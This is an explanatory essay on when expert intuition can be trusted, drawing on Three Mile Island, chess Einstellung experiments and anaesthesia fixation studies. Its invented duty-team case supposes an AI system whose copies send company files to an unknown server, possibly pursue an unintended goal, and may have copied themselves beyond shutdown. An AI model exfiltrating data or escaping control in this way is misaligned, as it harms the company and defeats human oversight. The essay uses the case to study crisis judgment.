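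Rules of thumb can also lead people to answer an easier question than the one they were asked. Kahneman and Klein describe a student, Julie, who could read fluently at age four, and ask what her average grade will be when she leaves university. Most people immediately think of a grade about as impressive as her early reading, although early reading and university grades are only loosely related. Similarly, a member of the duty team who asks herself whether a system is dangerous may instead judge whether it resembles dangerous things she has seen or read about.

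Knowledge of causes is a better candidate. It gave the chiefs at the World Trade Center reason to fear that the steel would fail, and an engineer could use it to conclude that a program cannot send data over a cable she has unplugged. But someone who relies on causes can usually state them, so her colleagues can weigh the reason itself without having to take her certainty as evidence.

A sense that something is wrong is the one real exception. Kahneman and Klein count recognizing that a situation is anomalous as part of genuine expertise. They mention doctors who realize that a case fits no familiar category and start deliberately searching for a diagnosis. A sense of anomaly rests on long experience of what is normal, so it can be reliable even when the situation is new. The third premise therefore doesn't apply to the feeling that there is an anomaly, though it still holds for feelings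 about what the anomaly is, what it will do or how to stop it.

### How weak the evidence is

An expert's certainty can be weak evidence when the problem is unfamiliar, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a team puts the chance that a system is dangerous at 30 percent before hearing from its senior member. On a familiar kind of problem, she might feel sure of danger in 80 percent of dangerous cases and 20 percent of harmless ones, so her certainty should raise the team's estimate to 63 percent. On an unfamiliar kind, the figures might be 55 and 45 percent, and her certainty should raise the estimate only to 34 percent. In practice the team would not know the second pair of figures, because she has no record on that kind of problem. If her experience came from a wicked environment, she might even feel sure of danger more often in harmless cases than in dangerous ones.

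Her certainty may also have little to do with the quality of her information. Kahneman and Klein note that people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy and redundant. If five reports all drew on one faulty monitor, their agreement would make her more confident but no more likely to be right.

*Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* tested predictions about how real conflicts would end and found no sign that formal analysis improved them. Game theorists, who analyse conflicts mathematically, were right in about a third of their forecasts, as were experts who used no formal method. Kesten Green describes a more successful procedure in *Structured analogies in forecasting*. Experts list as many similar past conflicts as they can, rate how similar each one is and match its outcome to the possible outcomes of the new conflict. An administrator then derives a forecast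 from their answers. Accuracy was 46 percent with this procedure, against 32 percent for unaided experts, who did only slightly better than chance. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* reports 45 percent for the same procedure, but the two studies are so alike that they should probably not count as separate evidence. Forecasts based on role-play did best, at 62 percent.

These results are a good reason to doubt that analysis always beats intuition. But even if analysis is just as unreliable, the sceptical argument still holds: a confident gut feeling about a decisive new judgment deserves little more weight than a hesitant one. If both methods are unreliable, the team should give more thought to which mistake would be worse and which it could undo. Analysis has the advantage that colleagues can check its steps, if there is time.

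### An invented case

In an invented case, a company sells an AI system that repairs other firms' software, and it is training a successor. At nine in the evening, copies of the system begin sending company files to a rented server that nobody on the duty team recognizes. Shortly before, the successor's error rate in training jumped. The current system scored almost perfectly on a safety test last week. A rival is about to release a similar product, and a government official has already called to ask what is happening. After reading the logs for a minute, the team's senior member is sure that an outsider has broken in, that the training run is damaged, that the system itself is harmless and that the team has until morning.

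The table lists eight judgments the team may have to make, starting with those that experience supports best. Each rating assumes a person with long experience in the relevant job, and no one would have long experience in all of these jobs.

| Judgment | Valid cues | Practice | Feedback | Support for intuition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a training run is failing technically | Good | Frequent | Quick and mostly clear | Strong |
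| Whether an intrusion is under way | Good, unless the intruder hides them | Frequent | Good on alarms, missing on undetected intrusions | Fairly strong |
| Whether stopping the system will work | Good for ordinary software, uncertain for this system | Frequent for ordinary software | Quick, but copies elsewhere may go unseen | Mixed |
| Whether a test score can be believed | Good for faulty tests, weak for later behaviour | Moderate | Often late or missing | Mixed |
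| How a government will respond | Some in law and procedure, few in politics | Little | Late and ambiguous | Weak |
| How a rival developer will respond | Few | Little | Late and ambiguous | Weak |
| Whether the system is pursuing an unintended goal | Largely unknown | Very little | Often missing | Very weak |
| How much time remains | Largely unknown | Almost none | Missing if the team acts in time | Very weak |

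These ratings are inferred from the two conditions, not measured. RAND, an American research organization, ran 26 games about AI crises between June 2025 and February 2026, with scenarios such as "Cyber Surprise" and "Remote Control". Its report describes what the players believed people would need in such a crisis. Those beliefs don't show how often the players' judgments would have been right.

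The training run comes first because engineers who train AI systems can watch the error rate continuously, see many runs, and usually soon learn whether a run has recovered. Some would still call the rating too generous, because the largest runs are rare, so an engineer may have learned mostly from small ones, and because bad data can spoil a system while the error rate looks normal. The senior member's certainty that the run has broken down deserves weight, but any certainty about what it has done to the successor deserves less.

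Security staff investigate alarms constantly and often find out what caused them, but their experience does not include the intruders who were never caught. In the scenario, an AI system using its own passwords might also leave much the same traces as a thief using stolen ones. The senior member may therefore have good reason to feel sure that files are leaving without permission, but much less reason to feel sure that an outsider is taking them. When she blames an outsider, she is making an inference from the data, as the microburst forecasters did.

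An engineer who shuts down a server can see within seconds that it has stopped, but not whether the system has started copies on machines the company does not control. Some specialists would put more trust in a judgment that stopping the system will work, because the company owns the computers and can cut their power, while others would put less trust in it, because a capable system might have copied itself before anyone intervened. Experience with stopping ordinary programs cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about what this system can do.

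An experienced tester can often tell that a test is faulty, for example because the system had seen the answers, and can check this within days. It is much harder to tell whether a good score predicts what the system will do elsewhere, because the tester learns of a mistake only if the system later misbehaves and somebody notices. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues are more hopeful about expert judgments of AI systems in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026). They say that important tasks in medicine, law, finance and intelligence analysis arguably meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions, and they build automated tests from the reasoning of experts in such fields. Shanteau listed intelligence analysts among the professions that perform poorly, though both views could be right about different tasks.

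In a first trial, Goldfarb and colleagues had two experts use written standards to rate AI systems' answers about the news. The experts' agreement was 0.83 and 0.69 on the quality of the sources cited and 0.72 on neutrality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is good evidence that experts can apply a shared standard, but it does not show that their ratings predict what a system will do in a crisis. The duty team needs to know whether last week's score predicts that.

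The conflict forecasts are the most direct evidence about predicting governments and rivals. They were right about a third of the time, which gives little reason to trust anyone's intuition about either. A former official probably knows which agency has the legal power to act and whom it will call first, so the table rates the cues for governments slightly above those for rivals. Kahneman and Klein also say that professionals of this kind tend to get better feedback on short-term tasks than on long-term ones. Her sense of what the agency will do tonight therefore deserves more trust than her sense of what the government will do next month.

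A system pursues an unintended goal if its behaviour consistently works towards a result its developers did not mean it to seek. The files on the rented server could be a sign of this, but a badly worded instruction or a stolen password could also explain them. Researchers who have investigated such behaviour might claim to recognize it, and they may have better grounds than the senior member. But they have learned from the cases somebody detected, and they may never have found out whether a system that seemed harmless really was. The sceptical argument applies most clearly to the senior member's certainty that this system is harmless, which may also decide whether the team stops it.

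Judging the time remaining is hard to learn because a team that acts early enough never finds out how long it had. Parts of the question do have definite answers, however. Suppose the company's most valuable files come to two terabytes and its connection can carry at most one gigabit per second. Copying them all would take at least about four and a half hours, so a complete copy could not leave before about half past one. That calculation is more useful than the senior member's feeling that the team has until morning, though the team would still not know how much harm the first few files could do.

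## Recognizing the wrong pattern at Three Mile Island

The duty team is invented, but a real crew faced a comparable problem before dawn on 28 March 1979, in the control room of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Within minutes, they mistook the problem for a familiar one and responded as they had been trained to. They cut back emergency cooling while the reactor was losing water, and about half of the core melted. Little radioactive material escaped, but the accident remains the worst at an American commercial nuclear plant.

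Much of what we know about the crew's reasoning comes from their testimony to the Kemeny Commission. President Jimmy Carter appointed the commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, and it published its report in October 1979.

### The plant

In a reactor of this type, the core heats water, called coolant, which pumps push around a closed loop. High pressure keeps the coolant liquid at about 600°F. In the steam generators, the coolant heats a separate supply of water, the feedwater, which boils into steam that drives the turbine. A tall tank called the pressurizer opens into the loop. It holds water with steam above it, and the steam acts as a cushion when the coolant expands or shrinks. A relief valve at the top opens if the pressure gets too high and should close when the pressure drops. If the valve leaks, operators can close a second valve in front of it, the block valve. If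 the loop loses too much pressure, pumps start automatically and force in more water, a process called high-pressure injection. At Three Mile Island, no instrument showed how much water covered the core, so the operators inferred it from the water level in the pressurizer.

### From four o'clock to 6:22

At 36 seconds after four o'clock, with the reactor at 97 percent power, the feedwater pumps began to stop. The coolant could no longer shed its heat, so it expanded and its pressure rose. The relief valve opened within a few seconds, as it should have, and after eight seconds the reactor shut itself down. A shutdown ends the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat and still needs cooling. By 13 seconds the pressure had dropped enough for the valve to close. Its control circuit cut the power that held it open, and a light on the panel went out. But the valve had stuck open, and coolant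 kept escaping through it.

The backup feedwater pumps had started, but someone had left the valves in their pipes closed. No feedwater reached the steam generators until an operator opened the valves eight minutes into the accident, so the crew had a second problem to deal with during the most important minutes.

After about two minutes, the pressure had fallen far enough for the injection pumps to start. The pressure kept falling, but the water level in the pressurizer rose quickly. Between four and five minutes into the accident, Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, shut off one injection pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other. About a minute later, the coolant began to boil. The crew also started draining water from the loop to lower the level.

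The leak continued for more than two hours. Just after five, the pumps that circulate the coolant began to shake badly. The crew shut off two of the four at 5:14 and the others at 5:41. Until then, the pumps had been driving a mixture of steam and water through the core, which had kept it fairly cool. Once they stopped, the steam and water separated, the water sank below the top of the core, and the fuel overheated. Someone finally closed the block valve at 6:22.

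### Why less cooling looked right

Operators say a plant has "gone solid" when water fills the pressurizer. Water hardly compresses, so without a cushion of steam, a small change in temperature can cause a large swing in pressure, which may damage pipes and valves. The crew's instructors had taught them to avoid going solid. Frederick told the Kemeny Commission that the fast-rising water level made him think too much water was being injected and the system would soon be solid. If he had been right, cutting the flow would have been correct.

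In normal operation, a high level in the pressurizer means there is plenty of water, because liquid fills the rest of the loop and any extra has to go into the pressurizer. That morning, the level rose for two other reasons. The leak was at the top of the pressurizer, so water moved up towards it. Then, as the pressure fell, the hot coolant began to boil, for the same reason that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. The bubbles took up room in the loop and pushed more water into the pressurizer. The crew relied on the level, as was right in normal operation, but it no longer indicated how much water was in the loop.

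The crew could have discovered that the coolant was boiling by checking their temperature and pressure gauges against a printed table, since water boils at a known temperature for any given pressure. But nobody had trained them to do this routinely.

### The signs that did not fit

| What the crew saw | What they inferred | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve's light went out | The valve had closed | The valve had lost power but stuck open |
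| The pressurizer level rose | The loop had too much water | The leak and the boiling were moving water into the pressurizer |
| The pipe leading from the relief valve was hot | It was still cooling after the valve had opened briefly | Coolant was still escaping through the valve |
| The pressure stayed low | They had no good explanation | The loop was leaking |
| An alarm warned of water in the reactor building's sump | They did not connect it with the relief valve | Escaped coolant was collecting there |
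| The coolant pumps shook | The pumps might be damaged | The pumps were moving steam as well as water |

The hot pipe was probably the best clue. One of the plant's emergency procedures listed a pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign that the relief valve was open. But this valve or one near it had been leaking slightly, and the crew were used to readings of about 200°F. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered a reading of about 230°F that morning and thought the pipe needed time to cool. The recorded temperature reached 285°F. The crew had learned from months of harmless high readings to discount a sign that now mattered, much as the duty team might learn from harmless alarms to ignore a real one.

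The crew did not revise their diagnosis as contrary evidence accumulated, which is a well-known example of a fixation error. The control room also made the diagnosis hard to revise. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with nothing to distinguish the important ones, and some of the relevant gauges were on the back of the control panel.

At least one person noticed that the situation was strange, though he did not know what was wrong. George Kunder, who was in charge of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 a.m. He told the Kemeny Commission that he had never seen the pressurizer level so high with the pressure so low, because the two had always behaved consistently.

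### Who closed the valve

It is unclear whose idea it was to close the block valve. Frederick testified that he closed it at the suggestion of a shift supervisor arriving for the next shift, which would mean that a newcomer saw what the crew had missed. He also testified that he and his colleagues closed it because they could think of nothing else to try.

The newcomer, Brian Mehler, probably helped because he had not spent two hours believing that the relief valve was shut. But Kunder had also come in from outside, more than an hour and a half before anyone closed the block valve, and he had not found the leak. The operators also risked little by closing the block valve, since they could reopen it if it made no difference. The pressure began to rise after they closed it, but they still did not fully understand the accident. They did not restore strong injection for almost another hour, although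 the core badly needed water.

### Davis-Besse, eighteen months earlier

Another crew had already made the same mistake. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio, with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The valve stuck because a relay was missing from its control circuit, according to a catalogue of near misses from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. The pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes, according to an incident report held by the NRC. The operators saw a high level in the pressurizer and stopped the injection. After about 20 minutes they discovered the leak and closed the block valve, and the core suffered no damage.

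They were lucky. The reactor was only six months old and was running at 9.5 percent power, about a tenth of the level at Three Mile Island, so the fuel produced far less heat after the shutdown.

Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, Joseph Kelly and Bert Dunn, discussed what had happened. On 1 November Kelly circulated a memo suggesting that the company give its customers guidance on when to stop injection. But Kelly worked in engineering, and another department handled training and procedures. Devanney's *A Little Background* describes a turf war between the two departments. By his account, Frank Walters of the other department replied sarcastically that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had turned out well. Devanney plainly sides with Kelly, but in the reply as he describes it, Walters clearly judges the operators' decision by its outcome.

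Dunn (1978), in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, was much blunter. He explained that the high level had misled the operators at Davis-Besse because the coolant was partly steam, and that the reactor had been losing water the whole time. If the reactor had been at full power, with fuel that had been in use for longer, he thought it "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered and the fuel perhaps damaged. He sent the warning on 9 February 1978, more than a year before the accident at Three Mile Island.

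Dunn also proposed a rule that operators should stop high-pressure injection in only two situations. The first is when the separate low-pressure pumps have steadily delivered more water than the high-pressure pumps could for at least ten minutes. The second is when the pressure has returned to normal and the coolant is no hotter than usual. Neither was true at Three Mile Island when Frederick cut the flow, so if he had followed the rule, he would have kept the pumps running without needing to know that the valve was open, or even that there was a leak.

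The rule did not reach the operators before the accident. Dunn addressed his memo to the company's licensing manager and copied it to ten people, including Kelly. Neither Walters nor his superior, Don Hallman, was on the list, although Hallman's department would have had to write the new procedures. An NRC-held index of exhibits from a Kemeny Commission hearing lists a second memo from Dunn and a later one from Hallman to another manager, Bruce Karrasch. Hallman was worried that continued injection might make plants go solid, the same fear that later led Frederick to cut the flow. This worry helped delay the warning against cutting it. Hallman got no clear answer in time, and the company sent out its guidance only after Three Mile Island.

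### What the simulator left out

Operators of these plants practised on a simulator that Babcock & Wilcox ran. It could reproduce ordinary operation and many single faults, but the Kemeny Commission found that it did not prepare operators for several failures at once. It also could not show the pressurizer level rising while the coolant pressure fell, as happened at Three Mile Island.

The training was worse than a simple gap in experience, because the pressurizer level was a good guide to the amount of water in every exercise, and each one gave operators another reason to trust it. Their feedback was quick, clear, and correct within the range of the simulator. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions seemed to hold, and operators couldn't tell from their own practice that the range had a limit. Some people at Babcock & Wilcox had a way to tell, because the level had risen at Davis-Besse while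 a real reactor was losing water.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is operator error, which is roughly the view Babcock & Wilcox took when the plant's owner sued the company after the accident. Some evidence supports it. The crew had a procedure that linked a hot pipe to an open valve, and they could not explain the falling pressure. The NRC's catalogue also notes that a valve stuck open as at Davis-Besse would cause severe damage only if operators made the error of not closing the block valve.

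But this does not explain why competent people made the error. The Davis-Besse crew had also stopped the injection because the pressurizer level was high, which suggests that the two crews had the cause in common. Derivan argues in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that this cause was their training. He was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse on the night of its incident, so he has a personal interest in the argument, but few people are better placed to make it. And if Walters did say that the Davis-Besse operators had acted correctly, the company could hardly call the same action an obvious mistake a year and a half later.

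The Kemeny Commission accepted that a minor incident became a serious accident because the operators did not leave the emergency cooling on. But it traced their actions to poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and the failure of several organizations to learn from earlier incidents. It thought that with so many weaknesses, an accident of this kind was bound to happen eventually.

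The sociologist Charles Perrow went further in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that occasional disasters are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody expected and that operators cannot understand at the time. Tight coupling means that one event follows another too quickly for people to step in. At Three Mile Island the feedwater pumps stopped, the backup feedwater had no open path, the relief valve stuck and its light misled the crew, all within about 13 seconds. Perrow thought that people could call the crew's decision an error only because they knew what came next. Extra safety devices might not help much, because they add complexity.

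Perrow describes persuasively how the accident looked from inside the control room. His claim that it was unavoidable is less persuasive, because Dunn had described the danger and supplied a rule that would have prevented it. Perrow could answer that a large company receives many warnings and cannot easily tell which ones matter, and that the next accident would have combined different failures. That may be true, but it supports only the weaker claim that some such accident will happen somewhere. The Kemeny Commission's explanation fits this accident best.

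### Intuition or instruments

The light showed whether the valve had power, but the crew read it as showing whether the valve was open. The duty team could make the same mistake with a console that confirms only that a stop command was sent. At Beznau, a Swiss plant where a relief valve stuck open in 1974, the operators found the fault in about three minutes because an indicator showed the valve's position. Beznau's reactor had a different design, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a better indicator could have saved the crew at Three Mile Island two hours.

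The pressurizer gauge, by contrast, correctly showed a high water level, but the crew misinterpreted what that meant. Perfect gauges would not have corrected their belief, although they might have helped the crew find the leak before it did much harm. The accident required both a misleading indicator light and a misleading habit of interpreting the level, so fixing either would probably have prevented it.

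The Three Mile Island crew's intuition worked much like that of Klein's fire commanders, and the usual action would nearly always have been right. But the officer in the burning house ordered his men out when the fire did not behave as he expected, while the crew kept to their diagnosis even though the pressure did not behave as they expected.

Three Mile Island therefore shows that sound training can still mislead people outside the range of conditions in which they learned it. Davis-Besse makes it unlikely that one weak crew was to blame. Two cases can't establish how often this happens, especially since investigators study accidents far more closely than the times when a trained response works. But they do show that a crew's record within the familiar range can't be used to find where that range ends. Dunn found the limit by analysing the data from Davis-Besse and working out when a high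 level would no longer mean plenty of water. The emergency procedures that the industry adopted after 1979 follow similar reasoning, since they require operators to keep the core cool whether or not they know what has gone wrong.

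## How expertise narrows what people consider

The crew at Three Mile Island held on to a familiar explanation for two hours. Psychologists have studied several ways that prior knowledge can keep people from considering alternatives.

The Einstellung effect, named after a German word for a mental set, occurs when a familiar method comes to mind on a particular problem and keeps a person from finding a better one. Cognitive entrenchment is rigidity in an expert's whole body of well-practised knowledge, so it persists across problems. A fixation error, like the one at Three Mile Island, is a diagnosis that people keep after the evidence points against it. Any of these can occur without the others. A chess player who plays a familiar five-move win and misses a three-move one shows the Einstellung effect but has not misdiagnosed anything. A beginner can make a fixation error with no expertise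 to become entrenched.

### Luchins's water jars

Abraham Luchins demonstrated the Einstellung effect in 1942 with arithmetic puzzles about water. In one example, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it into A once and into C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. Participants solved five problems in a row with this formula, B − A − 2C, then got two problems that also had a shorter solution. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, the formula still works, but it is easier to fill A and pour from it into C once, which leaves 23 − 3 = 20. More than 80 percent of participants kept using the formula, according to *Inflexibility of Experts* by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet.

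That meant only a little extra pouring. But the shorter method could solve the next problem and the formula could not. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, for instance, the formula gives 42, while A − C gives 25. Sixty-four percent of the participants failed to solve a problem of this kind, compared with 5 percent of a control group who had skipped the practice problems.

*Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure* explains that people are more likely to discover a better method once the old one fails, because while it works they get no sign that they need another. In *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, many participants who received counts, such as 8 people out of 1,000, converted them back into the probability format they had learned at school, even though most people find counts easier to work with.

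### A familiar checkmate

People with years of experience might behave differently from people who have only done a few practice problems. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested this with chess players, whose strength is unusually easy to measure because they earn ratings from their results against one another. The ratings have an average of 1,500 and a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 200.

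In the first experiment, the researchers showed players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked for the shortest win, with no time limit. One was the smothered mate, in which a player gives up the queen so that one of the opponent's own pieces blocks their king's escape. Good players all know it, and here it took five moves. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. Players who missed the three-move mate then saw an almost identical position, in which one black bishop stood on a different square and the smothered mate no longer worked. A group of weaker players saw only this second position.

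| Players | Average rating | Found the short mate when the familiar one was possible | Found it when the familiar one was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grandmasters | 2,554 | 100% | Not tested |
| 6 international masters | 2,443 | 50% | 100% |
| 11 masters | 2,305 | 18% | 100% |
| 11 candidate masters | 2,129 | 0% | 100% |
| 8 Class A players | 1,895 | Not tested | 63% |
| 8 Class B players | 1,677 | Not tested | 13% |
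| 8 Class C players | 1,506 | Not tested | 0% |

All the experts noticed the familiar smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter one. Those who failed to find the shorter mate were capable of it, because they found it as soon as the smothered mate was no longer possible. But with the smothered mate available, they did only about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did without it. That is a gap of about 600 rating points, at which the weaker player would almost never win a game.

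The groups were small, and the match between candidate masters and Class C players means little because both scored zero. A second experiment, with four other positions, better supports the figure. When a familiar move was available, the best players found the best move 92 percent of the time, masters 69 percent and candidate masters 35 percent. When it was not, players again about 600 points below each group found the best move 91, 66 and 47 percent of the time. In one position, the familiar move lost the game by force, yet only 13 percent of the candidate masters found the right one.

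Other experts did not expect the effect to be so strong. Bilalić and colleagues showed 12 of them both solutions to the first position and asked how many players would find the short mate. They guessed that 59 percent of candidate masters would find it, but none did. The players were just as surprised. When Bilalić and McLeod (2014) told players that the short mate had also been possible in the first position, one insisted, "It is a different problem; it must be."

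The researchers recorded the eye movements of new groups of candidate masters to find out what was blocking the better move. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that the players said they were looking for a shorter mate, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. The effect also persisted after its cause was removed. Players who had already seen the first position took 78 seconds to find the short mate in the second, while similar players who had not seen it took 37.

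*Using position rather than color at the traffic light* describes similar eye-tracking results for the water jars. But attention may not be the whole explanation. *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy*, from 2022, concludes that people on a different task could detect the better method but kept using the old one, because of how they understood the task and because they were unwilling to explore. In the first chess experiment, the players who failed were willing to search, but only for about eight or nine seconds before settling on the smothered mate. The grandmasters who succeeded needed only about seven seconds, so longer searching does not explain their success, but the experiment cannot show whether the others would have found the move if they had kept going.

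The duty team's senior member may sincerely believe that she has considered explanations other than an intruder, even though she spent the time looking at evidence about intruders. Her colleagues could ask her to suppose that no outsider has broken in and to explain the logs on that assumption. This might bring out an explanation she already knows, as moving the bishop did for the chess players, but it could not supply one she has never learned.

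### Entrenched knowledge

Erik Dane's 2010 paper *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* introduced the idea of cognitive entrenchment, which he defines as a high level of stability in a person's domain schemas. A schema is an organized network of facts, concepts and memories, and experts' schemas tend to be larger and have more connections, according to Law Department Management Blog's summary of the theory, *Cognitive entrenchment, a term that describes the rigidity that may encrust expertise*. These connections help an expert decide quickly, but they may also make it harder to change one belief without disturbing many others.

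Dane thinks experts can avoid becoming rigid, because entrenchment also depends on their work environment and where they direct their attention. People whose work keeps changing have to keep revising what they know, and people who spend some time on problems outside their field have other ideas to draw on. On his theory, an engineer who had seen the same alarms for ten years would be more entrenched than one who had moved between several kinds of system, even if both were equally skilled at the usual tasks.

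The theory is plausible, but the experiments cited as evidence that experts are rigid have mixed results. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* describes three experiments in which new tax rules interfered with experienced practitioners' reasoning and worsened their performance, while students learned the rules quickly and improved. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed the rules of bridge and found that deep changes disrupted experts more than novices. But the experts still played the altered game better, so their old knowledge was useful overall even though it interfered.

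Another well-known study reported that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water in a tilted glass. A more controlled replication found the opposite. Tenney et al. (2026) point out that articles often cite the first result without the second, and give Dane's article as an example.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) repeats the claim that experts often fail to come up with ideas outside their expertise, citing a 1998 study by Jennifer Wiley. Wiley used word puzzles, such as finding the word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", and found that people who knew a lot about baseball did worse when baseball suggested a wrong answer. Bilalić and colleagues object that knowing about baseball does not make someone an expert at word puzzles. They make a similar objection to studies of bridge players, arguing that bridge with new rules is a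 new game. They think these studies show only that experts have trouble outside their own field.

This is a fair objection to the claim that experts are rigid within their own field. But an unprecedented AI crisis may take experts outside their field without their noticing. In that respect, the tax practitioners may be a better guide than the chess players, because the rules of chess never change.

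### The blocked breathing tube

Fixation errors cause particular concern in anaesthesia, where *No simple fix for fixation errors* says they can contribute significantly to illness and death. In 1990 Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described several patterns of fixation. APSF's *On Reducing Fixation Errors*, from the American foundation for patient safety in anaesthesia, lists three:

- "This and only this": people consider only one diagnosis or solution. The duty team might explain every new log entry as the work of an intruder.
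- "Everything but this": people consider many possibilities but not the correct one. The team might check for an intruder, a faulty monitor and a badly worded instruction, and never ask whether the system is pursuing a goal of its own.
- "Everything is okay": people do not accept that there is a problem. The team might decide that the transfers are a routine backup.

*The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) describes a study in which Jenny Rudolph observed how fixation develops in a simulated operating room, with a computer-controlled mannequin as the patient. Each of 39 advanced anaesthesia residents, who are doctors training in the specialty, took over the care of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix out. Her blood oxygen soon began to fall. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant could each have explained the fall, but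 there was evidence against all three. The cause was mucus partly blocking the breathing tube, a problem the residents had learned about in training, though it does not always look the same.

Rudolph sorted the doctors into four groups by how they tackled the problem. The middle columns of the table give averages per doctor.

| Group | Doctors | Different diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favourite | Different treatment steps for a diagnosis | Solved the problem |
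|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Vagabonding | 17 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 7 |

The fixated doctors considered nearly four diagnoses each on average, but they kept returning to their favourite and often repeated the same step instead of going on to one that might have ruled it out. The vagabonding doctors, the largest group, considered more diagnoses than the successful ones but jumped between them without testing any properly, so advice to keep an open mind would probably have made them do worse. The successful doctors stayed with each diagnosis long enough to find out whether it was wrong.

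Morrison and colleagues built a computer model to explain the pattern. A simulated doctor starts with one diagnosis and runs tests that gradually produce evidence. The more plausible the diagnosis seems, the less weight the doctor gives to new evidence. Meanwhile, an alternative gains plausibility, and the doctor switches to it if it becomes more plausible than the first. In the main simulations, the fourth diagnosis was correct. If confidence greatly reduced the weight of new evidence, the doctor never gave up the first diagnosis. If confidence had little effect, the doctor reached the correct diagnosis but dropped it before the tests could confirm it. Doctors between these extremes succeeded, and faster testing could keep some of the others from dropping the correct diagnosis too soon.

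The researchers adjusted the model to reproduce Rudolph's results, so it offers an explanation of them rather than separate evidence. The model suggests that some stubbornness is useful, as long as a person uses the time it gives her to run tests that could prove her wrong. The duty team would find this harder than the doctors did. Anaesthetists have known ways to check a breathing tube, but the team may have no comparable test for an unintended goal.

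Rudolph concludes in *Into the big muddy and out again* that the failures came from limits in participants' reflection, communication and ability to notice and correct their own errors, not from weak technical knowledge. But all the participants were at a similar stage of training, so her study cannot show whether more experienced anaesthetists would have done better.

### Why the strongest players escaped

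The chess experiments compare levels of expertise and are the best evidence against the view that expertise makes people rigid. All six grandmasters found the short mate, and in each of the first two experiments success rose steadily with rating. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the way to avoid inflexibility is "not less expertise but more". They mention a similar result from Stephan Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner's study of Australian bushfire fighters. Most of the experts made opposite predictions about how a fire would spread depending on how the researchers presented the problem, but one senior expert did not.

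Bilalić and colleagues think the strongest players found the less familiar solution mainly because they knew more. That solution was also stored firmly in their memories, so it came to mind within a few seconds of searching, and in the second experiment they often saw it before the familiar one. This flexibility is still a form of recognition, so it can't help an expert with a type of AI behaviour that nobody has seen before.

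A third experiment came closer to testing flexibility. Its 12 players specialized in the same line of play, so they all knew the relevant patterns. In the first position, a standard pawn advance was the best move. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square, which made the advance a mistake. In the third, the bishop was still there, but a knight had also moved, which made the advance good again. Everyone solved the first two. Four of the five grandmasters solved the third, but none of the seven weaker players did. Most players thought of the advance but rejected it because of the bishop. The successful grandmasters were not satisfied with the other plans either, so they went back and worked out what the knight had changed.

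Five grandmasters are a small sample, but this suggests that great expertise can help people reconsider an idea as well as recognize one. However, the grandmasters could see the whole board, had ten minutes, and knew exactly how each piece could move, conditions that an AI crisis would not offer.

More experience is less likely to help if it is all of one kind. Crooks and McNeil found in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* that giving people more practice problems with the same formula made them perform worse afterwards. Luchins had thought that the amount of practice made no difference. Someone who has handled 500 intrusions and little else may therefore be more likely to see an intruder in the logs than someone who has handled 100 intrusions and many other kinds of failure. The duty team should ask what else its senior member has seen, as well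 as how long she has been doing the job. If none of it resembles what the system is doing now, she will have to work out the consequences as the grandmasters did, but without knowing the rules.

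## Whether experts can tell when they are outside their experience

The senior member of the duty team will work out the consequences from scratch only if she realizes that her experience doesn't cover the situation. Kahneman and Klein distinguish two abilities that might help her realize this. The first is noticing that a situation doesn't fit any pattern she knows, which real experts can often do. The second is telling a sound intuition from an unsound one by how it feels. Kahneman and Klein think that people in general, including experts, are poor at this.

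The expert has had years to learn what normal logs look like. To judge her own intuition, she would have to observe where it came from, and she has had no comparable practice at that.

People can even fail to notice an influence from a minute earlier. Suppose researchers ask one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, ask another group the same question with $30,000, and then ask both to estimate the average price. Kahneman and Klein would expect the two groups' estimates to differ by as much as $35,000, because the high figure makes people think of Mercedes and the low one makes them think of Volkswagens. People in such experiments are usually quite confident of their estimates and deny that the first number affected them. Similarly, if the first log entry the senior member reads mentions a password, she may lean towards suspecting an intruder without noticing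 that the entry influenced her.

### Why a neat story feels true

People become confident when the pieces of a story fit together, as in the earlier example of five reports from one faulty monitor. A person can sense whether the pieces fit without effort, but she has to stop and investigate the source of each one to find out whether it is reliable. Evidence she never received doesn't make the pieces fit any less well.

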